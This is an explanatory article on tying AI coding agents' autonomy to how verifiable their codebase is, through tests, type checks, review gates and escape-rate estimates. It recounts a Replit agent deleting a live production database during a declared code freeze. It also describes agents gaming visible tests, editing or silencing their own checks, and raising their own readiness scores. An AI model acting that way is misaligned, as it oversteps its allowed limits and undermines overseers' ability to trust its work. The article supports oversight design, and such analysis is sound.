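# Setting an AI agent's autonomy by how verifiable its environment is

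## What it means to set autonomy by verifiability

Setting an AI agent's autonomy by verifiability means letting the agent do more without human approval where people or tools can readily detect its mistakes. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to complete a task, for example by editing files and running programs. The idea could apply to many kinds of work, but most writing on it concerns software, because software teams already measure how well they check their code.

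A company might give the same agent a small job in each of two codebases. The first runs an online shop. It has several thousand automated tests, and its programming language has strict rules that reject code whose parts do not fit together. The second is a set of scripts that prepare the monthly accounts. The scripts have no tests, and their language accepts almost anything. Under the proposal, the agent may merge its change to the shop's code without anyone reading it, while a reviewer must check its change to the accounting scripts first. The agent is equally skilled in both codebases, but its mistakes are much more likely to be caught in the shop's code.

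People want a rule that ties autonomy to verifiability because agents produce more changes than people can read. *The Final Bottleneck* (Ronacher, 2026) points out that writing code used to take longer than reviewing it, and mentions one project, OpenClaw, with more than 2,500 proposed changes open at once. Reviewing now takes longer, according to *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026), because agents write a thousand lines in seconds and people read no faster than before. By November 2026, Kerner's *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* described review as a constraint on how fast code ships. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) concludes that human control has to shift from the code itself to the evidence about the code. The rule applies this idea by having reviewers spend their time on the changes with the weakest evidence behind them.

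### How software teams check a change

Suppose the shop's manager asks for a new rule that takes 20 off every order of 100 euros or more. The agent finds the function that adds up an order, edits it, runs the program and fixes whatever breaks. It then opens a pull request, a set of proposed code changes that the team can review before merging them into the project. The pull request shows the added and deleted lines, so a reviewer doesn't have to read the whole program.

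The automated checks run alongside that reading. A test suite is a collection of small programs that run parts of the code and compare the results with expected ones. One test might place an order of exactly 100 euros and check that the total is 80. The expected total is an oracle, which is whatever decides whether an observed behaviour is right. A specification or a person can also serve as an oracle. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues consider this decision harder to automate, and its automation more neglected, than generating test inputs. They write that where no automated oracle is adequate, the final source is a human, who may know of informal expectations and norms.

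A type checker reads a program's code before it runs and rejects combinations that cannot make sense, such as subtracting a customer's name from a price. Type strictness is how much of a program the checker must accept as consistent, and how few exceptions it allows. An ordinary type checker would still pass a version of the new rule that added 20 to each order, because the result is a number either way. Fowler (2024), in *Continuous Integration*, writes that typed languages catch many bugs but that far more get past the type checker, and he recommends tests to catch the rest.

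Continuous integration, the subject of Fowler's article, is the practice of merging everyone's changes into the shared code at least once a day and verifying each merge with an automated build. IEEE's *Continuous integration* describes the usual arrangement, in which a server monitors the project for changes. After each one, it fetches, compiles and analyses the code, runs the tests and publishes a pass or a fail.

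Verifiability is how reliably and easily people or tools can detect wrong work in a given setting. A fault is a defect in a change that makes the system behave differently than intended. Verifiability is hard to observe directly because doing so would require a list of the faults everyone has overlooked. Teams therefore rely on a signal, a measurable quantity that stands in for verifiability. The best known is code coverage, the share of a program's statements or branches that its tests execute. Others include type strictness and the presence of a formal specification, a precise mathematical statement of what a program must do, which a machine can use to check the program.

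A gate is a rule that grants or withholds an autonomy level based on one or more signals. The autonomy level is how much an agent may do before a person must approve, from suggesting a change to deploying one unreviewed. Most of the parts needed for a gate already exist. According to *About protected branches*, from the code-hosting service GitHub, a project's administrators can require a set number of approving reviews for every pull request, require particular automated checks to pass, and let a pull request merge automatically once it meets all the requirements. A verifiability gate would waive the approving review wherever the signal is high enough. Some vendors already compute such signals. Factory's *Agent Readiness*, for example, sorts code repositories into five levels by criteria that include type checkers and tests.

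### Capability, harm and reversibility

Verifiability is distinct from how good the agent is, how much damage an error would do, and whether anyone can undo the error, though discussions of agent autonomy tend to conflate them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines verifiability as the difficulty and cost of validating a task's outcome, and lists it separately from complexity, criticality (how severe the consequences of failure are) and reversibility. For example, a mathematical proof may be very hard to find but easy to check, while open-ended research is hard to check whether or not it is hard to do.

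An agent's capability is separate from the verifiability of the setting it works in, but both affect the escape rate, which is the share of all changes that are faulty and still pass every check. If an agent gets one change in a hundred wrong and the checks miss half of its faults, the escape rate is one in two hundred. If a worse agent gets ten in a hundred wrong and the checks again miss half, the rate is ten times as high. PostHog's *How much can you delegate to agents?*, a guide from a software company that uses agents heavily, therefore goes too far in saying that the right degree of delegation depends only on the task, not the model. Its claim holds only in the sense that a better model does not make its remaining errors any easier to see.

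The harm an error could do is a separate consideration from verifiability. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (2026) compares a payment engine, protected by strong tests, reviewer agents and clean rollback, with a project to automate documentation for which no canonical truth exists. Osmani would give the agent more autonomy on the payment engine, although errors in payments sound more dangerous. The example is a useful warning against setting autonomy by the name of the task. But it doesn't isolate the effect of verifiability, since part of the payment engine's autonomy comes from the rollback rather than the tests. A catch rate that is ample for documentation could also be far too low for payments, where each missed fault does more harm. Osmani therefore treats risk and reversibility as a ceiling on autonomy, however good the checks are.

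Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, ranks reversibility, or whether an error can be undone, above every other criterion because it "converts an error into a cost". *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that reversibility is a property of the action and does not depend on who authorises it, so a manager's signature does not make a deleted database recoverable. Software errors are unusually easy to undo because version control lets a team restore yesterday's code in minutes, but restoring the code does not recall the emails that the faulty version sent to customers.

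Work can be easy or hard to check and, independently of that, cheap or costly to undo. PostHog's own engineering supplies an example of each combination:

| | Cheap to undo | Costly to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to check** | Moving to a newer version of a library | Rewriting the parser that interprets every customer's database queries |
| **Hard to check** | Making code more readable for people | Changing an assumption built into every feature flag (a switch that turns a feature on for chosen users) |

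The engineer responsible for the parser barely read the new code, because a machine oracle could check its output. This high verifiability justified skipping the reading but not releasing the parser immediately, so the team first ran it in shadow mode, where it processed live queries without affecting anyone, and then switched over in stages.

### The argument for gates

The case for letting a signal decide how much an agent may do rests on five premises:

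1. Checks stop the faults they catch before those faults do harm.
2. The signal tracks how many faults the checks catch.
3. The checks measure what people want from the software.
4. The checks do not miss the same faults that the agent makes.
5. The signal keeps its meaning once agents and teams respond to it.

If all five hold, the checks miss few harmful faults where the signal is high. A person who read every change there would find little more, so their time is more useful elsewhere.

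A check prevents harm only if it can stop a faulty change from being merged. By default, GitHub's rules do not apply to administrators, so an agent using an administrator's account could merge a change that fails a check. GitHub also counts a required check as satisfied when its status is "skipped". Fowler observes that teams often run integration tests, which exercise several components together, only after merging a pull request, and by then a fault may already be live. Teams can fix these problems by changing their settings. Checks on pull requests offer less protection against what an agent does while it works. For example, an agent could delete a database table in the middle of a task, before it has submitted any change to check.

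Whether the signal tracks the catch rate is an empirical question. The hope is that a test suite works as a "bug detector", as Fowler's *Self Testing Code* puts it, and fails whenever someone introduces a fault. In *Continuous Integration*, Fowler imagines an imp that comments out lines and reverses conditions in the code. A sound suite would fail every time. Coverage, however, records only which code the tests run. In the shop, the test that expects 80 for a 100-euro order runs the new discount line, so that line counts as covered. But a discount of 20 percent and a discount of 20 euros both turn 100 into 80, so the test passes with either one. *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026) draws the same distinction between executing a line and verifying its effect.

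Signals are also hard to combine. Goswami (2026) argues in *Assurance Envelopes for Autonomous Coding Agents* that a type check, a test and a proof are different kinds of guarantee and do not lie on one scale of strength, so a surplus of one cannot simply make up for a lack of another. Similarly, Sion and April decline to compute a single trust score because nobody has an empirical basis for turning such mixed evidence into one number.

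Even a perfect set of checks can enforce the wrong thing. Sion and April set this out with a distinction from requirements engineering. Let R be what the stakeholders need, S the written specification, W the assumptions about the world in which the program will run, and P the program. Correct development then takes two conditions:

S ∧ W ⊨ R and P ⊨ S

The specification S and the assumptions W must together guarantee the requirement R, and the program P must satisfy S. Checking P against S tests only the second condition. The manager may specify a discount of 20 euros precisely but forget to exclude gift vouchers, which the shop sells at face value, leaving a gap between R and S. Or the specification may assume that every price is in euros, in which case W fails when the shop opens in Sweden, where 100 kronor is a small order. Tests, types and proofs would all pass in both cases. Ghanem concludes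 that no check on the code can detect an error in the requirement, and that only the owner of the requirement can settle what the system ought to do. Some of what people want is never written into a specification. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) counts software among the most inspectable domains for agents, but warns that a plausible change can introduce security problems or maintenance debt outside the paths that the tests cover.

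Agents often write the tests as well as the code, so the checks may not be independent. If the agent takes "20 off" to mean 20 percent where the manager meant 20 euros, it may well add a test that expects a 200-euro order to cost 160. The test passes, coverage is complete, and customers with large orders pay too little. Sion and April trace such cases to a single misreading of the specification that shapes both the program and its tests, so the two agree but are both wrong. Having a second agent write the tests helps only if that agent does not pick up the misreading, for instance from the first agent's code. Two agents that run on the same model may also share blind spots from their training. Ghanem defines an action as verifiable only to the extent that an oracle independent of the acting model exists. The usual signals do not meet that standard, because a coverage figure is the same whoever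 wrote the tests.

Finally, a gate gives people a reason to manipulate the signal it depends on. A team that wants its agent to merge freely can raise coverage with tests that run code without checking the results. The agent is under pressure too, because it edits until the visible tests pass, so the tests act as a reward. Sion and April note that far more programs pass a finite set of tests than satisfy the specification, and nothing in the loop steers the agent towards those that satisfy it. The agent may also be able to change the check. *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* describes a set-up in which the agent can leave a value untyped and silence the resulting warning with a comment, provided that it gives a reason. This is a sensible way to keep warnings manageable, but it becomes a problem if the number of warnings also determines whether a person reads the code. Fowler's imp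 can alter the product but not the tests, whereas a coding agent can usually edit both, and writing tests is often part of its task.

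## Policies that tie autonomy to verifiability

AutoGPT, an open-source agent project, tells agents working on its backend not to open a pull request until test coverage reaches 80 percent, according to GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* That rule controls when an agent may submit work, but does not by itself remove the need for human review. Under GitLab's *AI-Assisted Development Playbook*, automated checks run first and a human reviews whatever passes them. Fullsend (2026), an open design project for autonomous software development, aims to handle routine changes without human intervention. It lists test coverage and mature continuous integration among the things a repository needs before people trust agents with it.

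An accident in 2025 shows why good checks are not enough to justify that trust. During a publicised trial, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live production database, although the user had declared a code freeze. The error was easy to detect by querying the database, but by then the harm was done. Checks on pull requests do not cover such mid-task actions. As Ghanem recounts, the data was restored from a snapshot, and the company then separated development data from production data, improved rollback and added a planning mode in which the agent cannot act. These measures limit what the agent can reach and how long the damage lasts, but they do not make mistakes easier to detect.

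Most published policies treat verifiability as one of several conditions for autonomy. They differ in their other conditions and in whether they grade the action, the task, the agent's record or the codebase.

### Ghanem's five criteria

Ghanem, writing in July 2026, grades each action separately, so the same agent may have a free hand with one and need approval for another. Five criteria set the highest level that an action can have:

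- **Consequence:** how severe the harm is if the action is wrong.
- **Reversibility:** whether, and how quickly, someone can undo it.
- **Time-criticality:** whether the decision must come sooner than a competent person could review it.
- **Verifiability:** whether an independent oracle exists for the property at stake.
- **Adversarial exposure:** whether an attacker can shape the action's inputs, or the action alters something the checks depend on, such as a detection threshold.

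An "accountable owner", a named person who answers for the results, decides what counts as high or low on each. The levels then follow from this rule:

| Highest level | What the agent may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| **L4, full autonomy** | Acts, and people learn of it afterwards or not at all | Undo is automatic and fast, consequence is low, verifiability is high and adversarial exposure is low |
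| **L3, bounded autonomy** | Acts within preset limits while a person can halt it and audits a sample | The decision cannot wait for review and the action is reversible or verifiable; or the action meets all the L4 conditions except one |
| **L2, approved autonomy** | Prepares the action and carries it out once a person approves | Consequence is high or undoing is hard, and there is time for an informed review |
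| **L1, advisory** | Proposes, while a person decides and acts | Verifiability is low, and consequence or adversarial exposure is high |
| **L0, manual** | Supplies information at most | The rule never requires this level |

Some decisions stay with people in every case, including changes to the specification, changes to the agent's limits and the disabling of a control.

Suppose the shop's agent wants to merge its new discount rule. Ghanem allows L3 for code with no security-sensitive surface, on three conditions. Deterministic tests and a reviewer built on a different model must check the code, the team must be able to revert the merge, and someone must have measured whether the reviewer tends to miss the agent's faults (the coincident-failure ratio). At L3, nobody approves each merge, but a supervisor reads a sample of the agent's changes and can stop the agent.

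If the agent instead changes how customers log in, the limit is L2. A person must judge the code before reading the agent's rationale, and must approve the merge. Better tests would not raise this limit, because a flaw in authentication could do great harm and the team has time to review the change.

The rule leaves some room for dispute in both cases. The discount change seems to meet all four conditions for L4, yet Ghanem assigns it L3 without naming the condition it fails. The login change has a high consequence, which points to L2, but if it met the other three L4 conditions it would also qualify for L3, which allows one failed condition. Ghanem could answer that login code also faces attackers, so it fails two. Two careful teams could still assign different levels to the same change, especially since each sets its own thresholds. Ghanem concedes that this makes organisations hard to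 compare.

Ghanem also argues against requiring people to approve every action. Ghanem predicts that reviewers will stop checking properly when an agent produces many actions and most are right, so auditing a sample of a well-bounded stream would catch more faults. This prediction rests on older research in which both experts and novices grew complacent about reliable automation. Ghanem reports no experiment, so it is still a hypothesis for coding agents. A team could test it by planting known faults in the stream and comparing how many each kind of review finds.

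### PostHog's grid

PostHog assigns an autonomy level to each of the four combinations in the earlier table:

- **Level 0:** hard to check and costly to undo. The agent only assists.
- **Level 1:** hard to check but cheap to undo. A person stays in the loop and judges the result.
- **Level 2:** easy to check but costly to undo. The agent does the work, and a final safety check comes before the merge.
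- **Level 3:** easy to check and cheap to undo. The agent works alone.

PostHog considers Level 2 the usual maximum for development work in 2026. So far, Level 3 is used for small jobs such as updating dependencies, fixing style warnings and adding tests to existing code.

PostHog's order for the two middle levels puts checking first, whereas Ghanem calls reversibility the most important criterion. The difference is smaller in practice, since Level 2 keeps a safeguard before anything irreversible happens. PostHog's placement of Level 1 is harder to defend. PostHog counts these tasks as easy to undo because the code stays in draft until a human has verified it. If mistakes are easy to undo only because of that review, their being easy to undo can't justify dropping it.

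The grid does not account for how much harm a mistake would do before someone undoes it, or for whether an attacker is involved. PostHog partly fills this gap with a deny list. Its approval agent, StampHog, sends any change that contains a listed keyword to a human. Such a list is simple to run, but it would miss a dangerous change that contains none of the keywords.

The grid is most useful as a guide to changing a task's level. Engineers can make errors less damaging by doing a dry run of changes first, giving the agent narrow credentials, or putting new code behind a feature flag. PostHog also suggests having a language model judge work that needs taste. By Ghanem's definition, this raises verifiability only if the judge does not share the agent's blind spots.

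### Delegating only what someone can verify

In February 2026, Tomašev and colleagues proposed "contract-first decomposition", in which a delegator hands over a task only if its outcome can be verified precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator keeps splitting the task until every part matches an available check, such as a unit test or a formal proof. The proposal envisions a market in which agents hire other agents, so the contract sets the verification method in advance and the hired agent is paid only after its work passes.

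The monthly accounts from the earlier example could be divided this way. "Prepare the accounts" has no obvious test, but parts of the task do. Converting the bank's file into a table can be checked because the totals must agree, and matching payments to invoices can be checked at least where the reference numbers are present. The commentary for the directors remains a matter of judgement however finely it is divided, so under the framework it goes to a person. PostHog's engineers did something similar with the feature-flag change described earlier. An engineer made the risky core migration by hand and left agents to carry the new logic into the company's JavaScript, PHP, Ruby and Flutter libraries.

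When a task is split, parts that pass separately can still fail together. The conversion step might produce amounts in cents while the matching step reads them as euros, and each could pass its own tests. A test of the assembled accounts would catch the error, but the task was split because there was no such test. Splitting works best where the connections between the parts are easy to specify.

Tomašev and colleagues also make autonomy depend on stakes and reversibility, not just verifiability. They would let agents hold standing permissions for routine, reversible work. In high-stakes settings, a permission lasts only as long as the task and may need human approval, and the system withdraws it at once if the agent's reputation drops suddenly or a monitor flags suspicious behaviour. If a task fails, the delegator may automatically reassign it when the effects can be undone, but must stop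 or call a human when the task is critical and irreversible.

### Levels that an agent can lose

In *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026), an agent earns each level of autonomy with evidence from its own record, separately for each class of task. At L0 the agent proposes code, and at L1 it edits files with a person's approval. At L2 it hands back finished edits without needing approval at every step, and a person reviews only the work that lacks proof or has contradictory evidence. At L3 several sessions and sub-agents can build on each other's work, and at L4 the agent can merge and deploy within a set policy.

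The gate for L2 depends mainly on the unverified hand-back rate, the share of code-changing episodes that end with no check after the last edit. The proposed gate for L3 requires proof for at least 95 percent of the tasks an agent marks as complete, and a record of exactly which file versions passed from one agent to another. L4 also requires a signed record of origin for every product, and results that an oracle has confirmed. An agent automatically drops a level if a new version of the model pushes the hand-back rate over its threshold.

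Khan and Kumar K S studied 45 sessions in which one developer used one coding product. They estimate that 23.4 percent of code-editing episodes ended unverified (95 percent confidence interval 17.1 to 35.7). Of the 322 to-do items that the agent marked complete after editing, only 136 (42 percent) had any proof between the edit and the claim. One developer's history cannot establish a general rate, but it shows how far ordinary use can be from a 95 percent target. Test runners made up 4.5 percent of the agent's checks. More often it ran the edited script, sent a request to a local server or opened the page in a browser, so a gate that recognised only unit tests would have missed most of its checks.

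The prototype currently records that a check ran but ignores whether it passed, so a failed test counts as proof. The authors list fixing this as their first improvement because the higher levels depend on it. Even after that fix, the hand-back rate would measure how diligently the agent runs checks more than how strong those checks are, so an agent that ran one trivial test after every edit would score perfectly. Soei also doesn't enforce the levels yet. It only observes, and the component that would grant and withdraw permissions is still a plan.

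### Scoring the codebase

Readiness scores grade a repository before agents start work on it. The reasoning behind them appears in CNCF's *When AI agents become contributors* (2026), a developer's account of building KubeStellar Console with coding agents. Giving the agents more freedom tended to make their failures worse. The developer concluded that an agent can do more only if the surrounding code measures more, and the project now runs 63 automated workflows and 32 nightly test suites.

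Several vendors have turned this idea into a product. Factory's *Introducing Agent Readiness* (2026) describes a score that rates repositories on more than 60 pass-or-fail criteria. To reach one of five levels, a repository must pass 80 percent of the criteria for that level and all the levels below it. Factory, which sells a coding agent, presents Level 3 as the minimum for autonomous work in production and expects agents at that level to handle bug fixes, tests, documentation and dependency upgrades. It puts the web framework Express at Level 2 and the database CockroachDB at Level 4. Larridin (2026), another vendor, requires a repository to pass only half of a level's checks, so the two scores could easily differ for the same repository.

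Other scores add up weighted points. Galarza, in *Codebase Readiness*, gives tests 25 percent of the total, documentation 15 and type safety 10. Galarza's *Four Dimensions of Agent-Ready Codebase Design* explains that a high mark for tests means coverage above 70 percent on the critical paths and a suite that finishes in under five minutes. AgentReady's *Attributes Reference* assigns 10 percent to tests, 8 to type annotations and 7 to a file of instructions for the agent. *Agent-Compatible Code*, a design note from the Fullsend project, suggests requiring type safety as well as test coverage for autonomy, but leaves open whether languages with optional typing are safe enough.

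Most of Factory's criteria only check whether a file exists or a setting is on. AgentReady awards 40 points out of 100 for having test files and 20 for configuring a program to run them, and 60 points is a pass. A repository can therefore pass without measuring test coverage, and AgentReady states that it does not assess whether the tests are well written. Factory uses a language model to do the grading, and repeated runs gave different scores. The variance fell from an average of 7 percent to 0.6 percent after Factory began basing each evaluation on the previous report, but an early misjudgement could now persist from one report to the next.

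The score also combines documentation, which helps an agent avoid mistakes but does little to expose the ones it makes, with tests, which can expose them. Good documentation can therefore make up for weak tests. A combined score may be reasonable for predicting how productive an agent will be, which is the vendors' main concern, but it is a poor basis for deciding that nobody needs to read the code. Factory even offers to have an agent open pull requests that fix the failing criteria, so under a gate based on this score, an agent could help to increase its own autonomy.

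The vendors also have an interest in the result. Galarza's assessment is free, but the same page advertises consulting retainers of $15,000 to $60,000 a month. Factory claims that a readier codebase makes any agent more effective, but reports no trial in its launch post.

### Precedents in aviation and driving

Aviation regulators have long required more checking where a failure could do more harm. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, sorts software into five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. At Level C, tests must execute every statement. Level B also requires them to cover every outcome of every decision, and Level A adds evidence that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself (modified condition/decision coverage).

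Suppose the shop's discount applies when an order reaches 100 euros and contains no gift voucher. One qualifying order executes the discount statement, but decision coverage also needs an order that gets no discount. The Level A criterion needs three orders: one that qualifies, one that fails only because it is too small, and one that fails only because it contains a voucher. DO-178C also expects developers to derive their tests from the requirements and use coverage to find what those tests missed. A team that writes tests merely to reach a coverage percentage is not following that procedure.

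A readiness score bases an agent's freedom on the checks a project already has. DO-178C instead bases the amount of checking software needs on the harm it could cause. A gate could combine the two by requiring more checks for the shop's payment code than for its product pages, rather than setting one coverage threshold for the whole shop.

Automated driving is a precedent for limiting autonomy to particular surroundings. SAE International's standard J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as road type, weather and time of day. The original version of UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane-keeping, allowed cars to drive themselves at up to 60 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing lanes. When a car is about to leave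 those conditions, the system must prompt the driver to take over.

Luong Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, apply both ideas to agents in banks, insurers and hospitals. Their "operational envelope" lists the actions an agent may take, the subjects it may deal with, the rules it must never break, the regulations that apply and its autonomy level. A higher level requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark. They present this as a design requirement, not a proven result. They describe an agent at a Vietnamese bank that screened new customers in a trial where its decisions had no live effect. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a setting dropped the accents from Vietnamese names, a fault that its performance on familiar cases had not revealed.

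The point where a codebase becomes hard to verify is rarely as visible as the end of a motorway. Tests fall out of date, or someone adds a component without any, while the agent's permissions stay the same. A gate modelled on the driving rules would have to measure signals of verifiability continually and return control to a person when they fall too low.

### Autonomy as a design choice

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang argue that neither an agent's surroundings nor its ability should determine how much it does alone. They argue that a developer can hold both constant and still choose among five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. In their example, a research agent has the same model, tools and request at every level. When the user is an operator, the agent suggests search terms while the user plans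 the work. When the user is an observer, the agent delivers a finished report, and the user's only control is an emergency off-switch.

Some reasons for giving an agent less autonomy have nothing to do with catching errors. A user may want to learn the skill the agent would otherwise use, or the work may need a person who can be held legally responsible for it. A policy based only on verifiability would overlook both reasons.

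Their proposal for "autonomy certificates" does take the environment into account. An outside body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its technical specifications and its surroundings, and a change to either could invalidate the certificate. An agent that moved from a document editor to a shared whiteboard, for example, would need a new one. This is compatible with a verifiability gate as long as the gate sets a maximum and lets people choose less autonomy. The shop's manager might keep a reviewer on changes that the agent could safely merge alone, because new developers learn the code by reading them.

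## What a verifiability signal has to predict

Before a team waives human review, it needs an estimate of how many faulty changes will then get through. Two rates determine the answer. The fault rate *f* is the share of the agent's changes that are faulty, and the miss rate *m* is the share of those faulty changes that pass the automated checks. Multiplying them gives the escape rate:

escape rate = *f* × *m*

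Coverage, type strictness and similar signals describe the checks, so at best they help to estimate *m*. Teams usually have to estimate *m* from faults other than the agent's, such as old bugs. Using that estimate in the formula assumes that the checks are no more likely to miss the agent's faults than these other faults, which is doubtful if the agent also wrote the tests.

Suppose the shop's agent submits 1,000 changes and 100 of them are faulty, so *f* is 10 percent. If the checks catch 80 percent of the faulty changes, 20 get through, and the escape rate is 2 percent of all submitted changes. If the checks catch only half, 50 get through, and the escape rate is 5 percent.

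A team that merges whatever passes also wants to know what share of the passing changes is faulty. If the checks never reject a sound change, 900 sound changes pass along with the 20 faulty ones, and the faulty share is 20 in 920, or 2.2 percent. The general formula is:

faulty share of passing changes = *fm* / (1 − *f* + *fm*)

False alarms increase this share. If the checks wrongly reject 90 of the 900 sound changes and still pass 20 faulty ones, the share rises to 2.4 percent.

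| Agent's fault rate | Faults the checks catch | Escape rate | Faulty share of passing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 2% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 5.3% |
| 2% | 50% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 80% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The better agent lets fewer faults through with the weak checks (1 percent) than the worse agent does with the strong ones (2 percent). A gate based only on the codebase would still require review for the better agent and let the worse one merge without it.

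Most tasks end in a merge because agents retry after a failed test. If every new attempt were as likely to be faulty as the first, the second formula would give the faulty share of merged changes. That share will be lower for an agent that finds the cause of the failure, and may be higher for one that only makes the failing test pass.

### When review is worth its cost

A simple gate follows from these rates: skip the review if the harm it would prevent, on average, is smaller than its cost. Let *q* be the faulty share of passing changes, *r* the share of the remaining faults that a reviewer would catch, *H* the average harm from a fault that gets through, and *C* the cost of reviewing one change. The team skips review when

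*q* × *r* × *H* < *C*, or equivalently *q* < *C* / (*rH*)

Suppose a review takes 50 euros of an engineer's time, the reviewer catches 60 percent of the remaining faults, and an average fault costs the shop 2,000 euros. The threshold is then 50 / (0.6 × 2,000), or about 4.2 percent. With the worse agent and the strong checks, a review prevents about 26 euros of harm per change, so it isn't worth 50 euros. With the same agent and the weak checks, it prevents about 63 euros of harm, so it is worth doing. With the better agent and the weak checks, it prevents about 12 euros of harm, so it isn't worth doing.

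Teams may easily overestimate *r*, because the tests have already missed the faults left at this stage, and some will be hard for a person to see too. Ghanem recommends measuring reviewers by the share of planted faults they catch, and argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not really reviewing.

Irreversible harm raises *H*, which lowers the threshold. If the team can withdraw a wrong discount within minutes, a fault might cost 200 euros, and the threshold rises to 42 percent. If a fault could erase customer records that have no backup, at a cost of 200,000 euros, the threshold falls to about 0.04 percent, or one change in 2,400. None of the combinations in the table comes close to that, even though the checks are just as good.

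Averages can also hide rare but severe losses. The rule treats a certain loss of 200 euros and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 200,000 euros as equal, but the larger loss might close the shop. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's risk as the probability that it breaks a constraint multiplied by the expected severity. The paper leaves risk out of its overall reliability score, because averaging it with other qualities would obscure rare catastrophes, and treats safety as a hard constraint instead. A gate could likewise limit the worst possible harm, whatever the cost comparison shows.

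### Four questions about a signal

To use this rule, a team has to turn a signal such as 85 percent coverage into a miss rate. Research on testing often answers a different question. Groce, Alipour and Gopinath (2014), in *Coverage and Its Discontents*, distinguish asking whether a suite is good enough to stop testing from asking which of two suites will find more faults. For gates, it helps to separate four questions:

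1. Which of two test suites for the same program catches more faults?
2. Which of two projects has the better checks?
3. How likely are the checks to catch a fault in this particular change?
4. How high must the signal be before the team can safely skip review?

A correlation can help a developer choose between two test suites for one program. Groce and colleagues explain that even with a moderate correlation (0.30 on Kendall's scale, which compares rankings), the suite with higher coverage is roughly twice as likely to be better than worse. A developer who picks that suite will still be wrong about one time in three.

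The same correlation can't set a safe threshold, because it ignores how many faults the suites catch overall. Consider two programs, each with three test suites:

| Coverage | Faults caught in program A | Faults caught in program B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 79% | 20% |
| 75% | 89% | 30% |
| 90% | 99% | 40% |

Coverage correlates perfectly with fault detection in both programs, but at 90 percent coverage the checks miss 1 percent of faults in program A and 60 percent in program B. An agent with a 10 percent fault rate would therefore have an escape rate of 0.1 percent in A and 6 percent in B. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar distinction about an agent's confidence in its own work. Discrimination is whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails, and calibration is whether it succeeds 80 percent of the time when it is 80 percent confident. Discrimination is enough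 to rank test suites, but setting a threshold requires calibration.

A low correlation also doesn't prove that a signal is useless. In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) point out that a signal's correlation with fault detection cannot reach 1, because a test suite either catches a given fault or doesn't. Under their assumptions the maximum is about 0.8, and it drops to 0.58 if suites catch the fault 10 or 90 percent of the time. In one of their examples, 23 of 6,068 tests revealed a real fault. A random tenth of the tests would catch it 91 percent of the time, so the outcome varied too little between suites to leave much for any signal to predict. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend estimating the probability of detection itself.

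Two studies from 2014 can seem to contradict each other because they made different comparisons. One compared 250 Java projects and found that coverage strongly predicted how many mutants (copies of a program with one small deliberate fault) the tests detected. The other compared suites within each of five projects and found a much weaker relationship among suites with the same number of tests. The comparison across projects is more relevant to a company deciding where to try an agent first, and the comparison within projects to a team wondering whether one suite is better than another of the same size. Neither study gives the probability that tests will miss a real fault in a future change.

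A project-wide average can be badly misleading about a single change, because a codebase may have 90 percent coverage while the agent is editing the other 10 percent. Chen and colleagues propose a more specific measure, probabilistic coupling, which is the probability that a test meeting some goal, such as running a certain line, also reveals a particular fault. If four tests run the shop's discount line and only one fails when the code takes off 20 percent instead of 20 euros, the coupling between that line and that fault is 0.25. But a team can calculate this only for known faults, so applying it to a new change means assuming that new faults will resemble old ones.

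### Measuring escapes directly

A team can avoid much of this guesswork by planting faults. It makes copies of the codebase, inserts a known fault into each, and submits them as ordinary pull requests without merging any. The share that passes is an estimate of *m*. This tests the gate as it runs in practice, including its settings. *Silent Success* (2026) reports a release gate that counted checks as passed when it had never run them. For a fault that only those checks could catch, the miss rate was 100 percent, however well the tests were written.

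Ghanem suggests including matching changes without faults to measure false alarms too, and reporting the miss rate separately for each type of fault. Checks that are good at finding memory errors may be poor at finding mistakes in access rules. The team should repeat the exercise whenever it changes the agent's model or the checker's model, since a new model may make or miss different faults.

Planting faults makes it possible to calculate a miss rate, because the total is known. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a 2025 competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, AI systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities, a miss rate of 14 percent. With so few faults, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 8 to 25 percent, even if the 63 are treated as a random sample. The systems also found 18 previously unknown flaws in real code, but these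 don't give a miss rate, because nobody knows how many others were there.

A miss rate also depends on which faults it is measured on. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, collected 73,785 faulty programs written by language models. They removed the 43,272 whose faults almost any test would reveal, then kept only the fault that was hardest to detect for each task, which left 6,066. Test suites that met coverage or mutation targets made 32 to 39 percent of these programs behave wrongly, but flagged only 1 to 2 percent as wrong, mainly because the tests' expected results were incorrect. A miss rate of 98 percent based on this study does not belong in the escape-rate formula, because the selected faults are about 8 percent of the original collection and the easier ones also count towards an agent's fault rate.

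A team can estimate *q* by auditing a random sample of the changes that merged without review, which avoids the question of whether planted faults are realistic. An experienced engineer examines each sampled change much more thoroughly than an ordinary reviewer would, and the share found to be faulty is the estimate. The sample has to be drawn from all the unreviewed changes, because looking only at those that caused complaints would miss the faults nobody has noticed.

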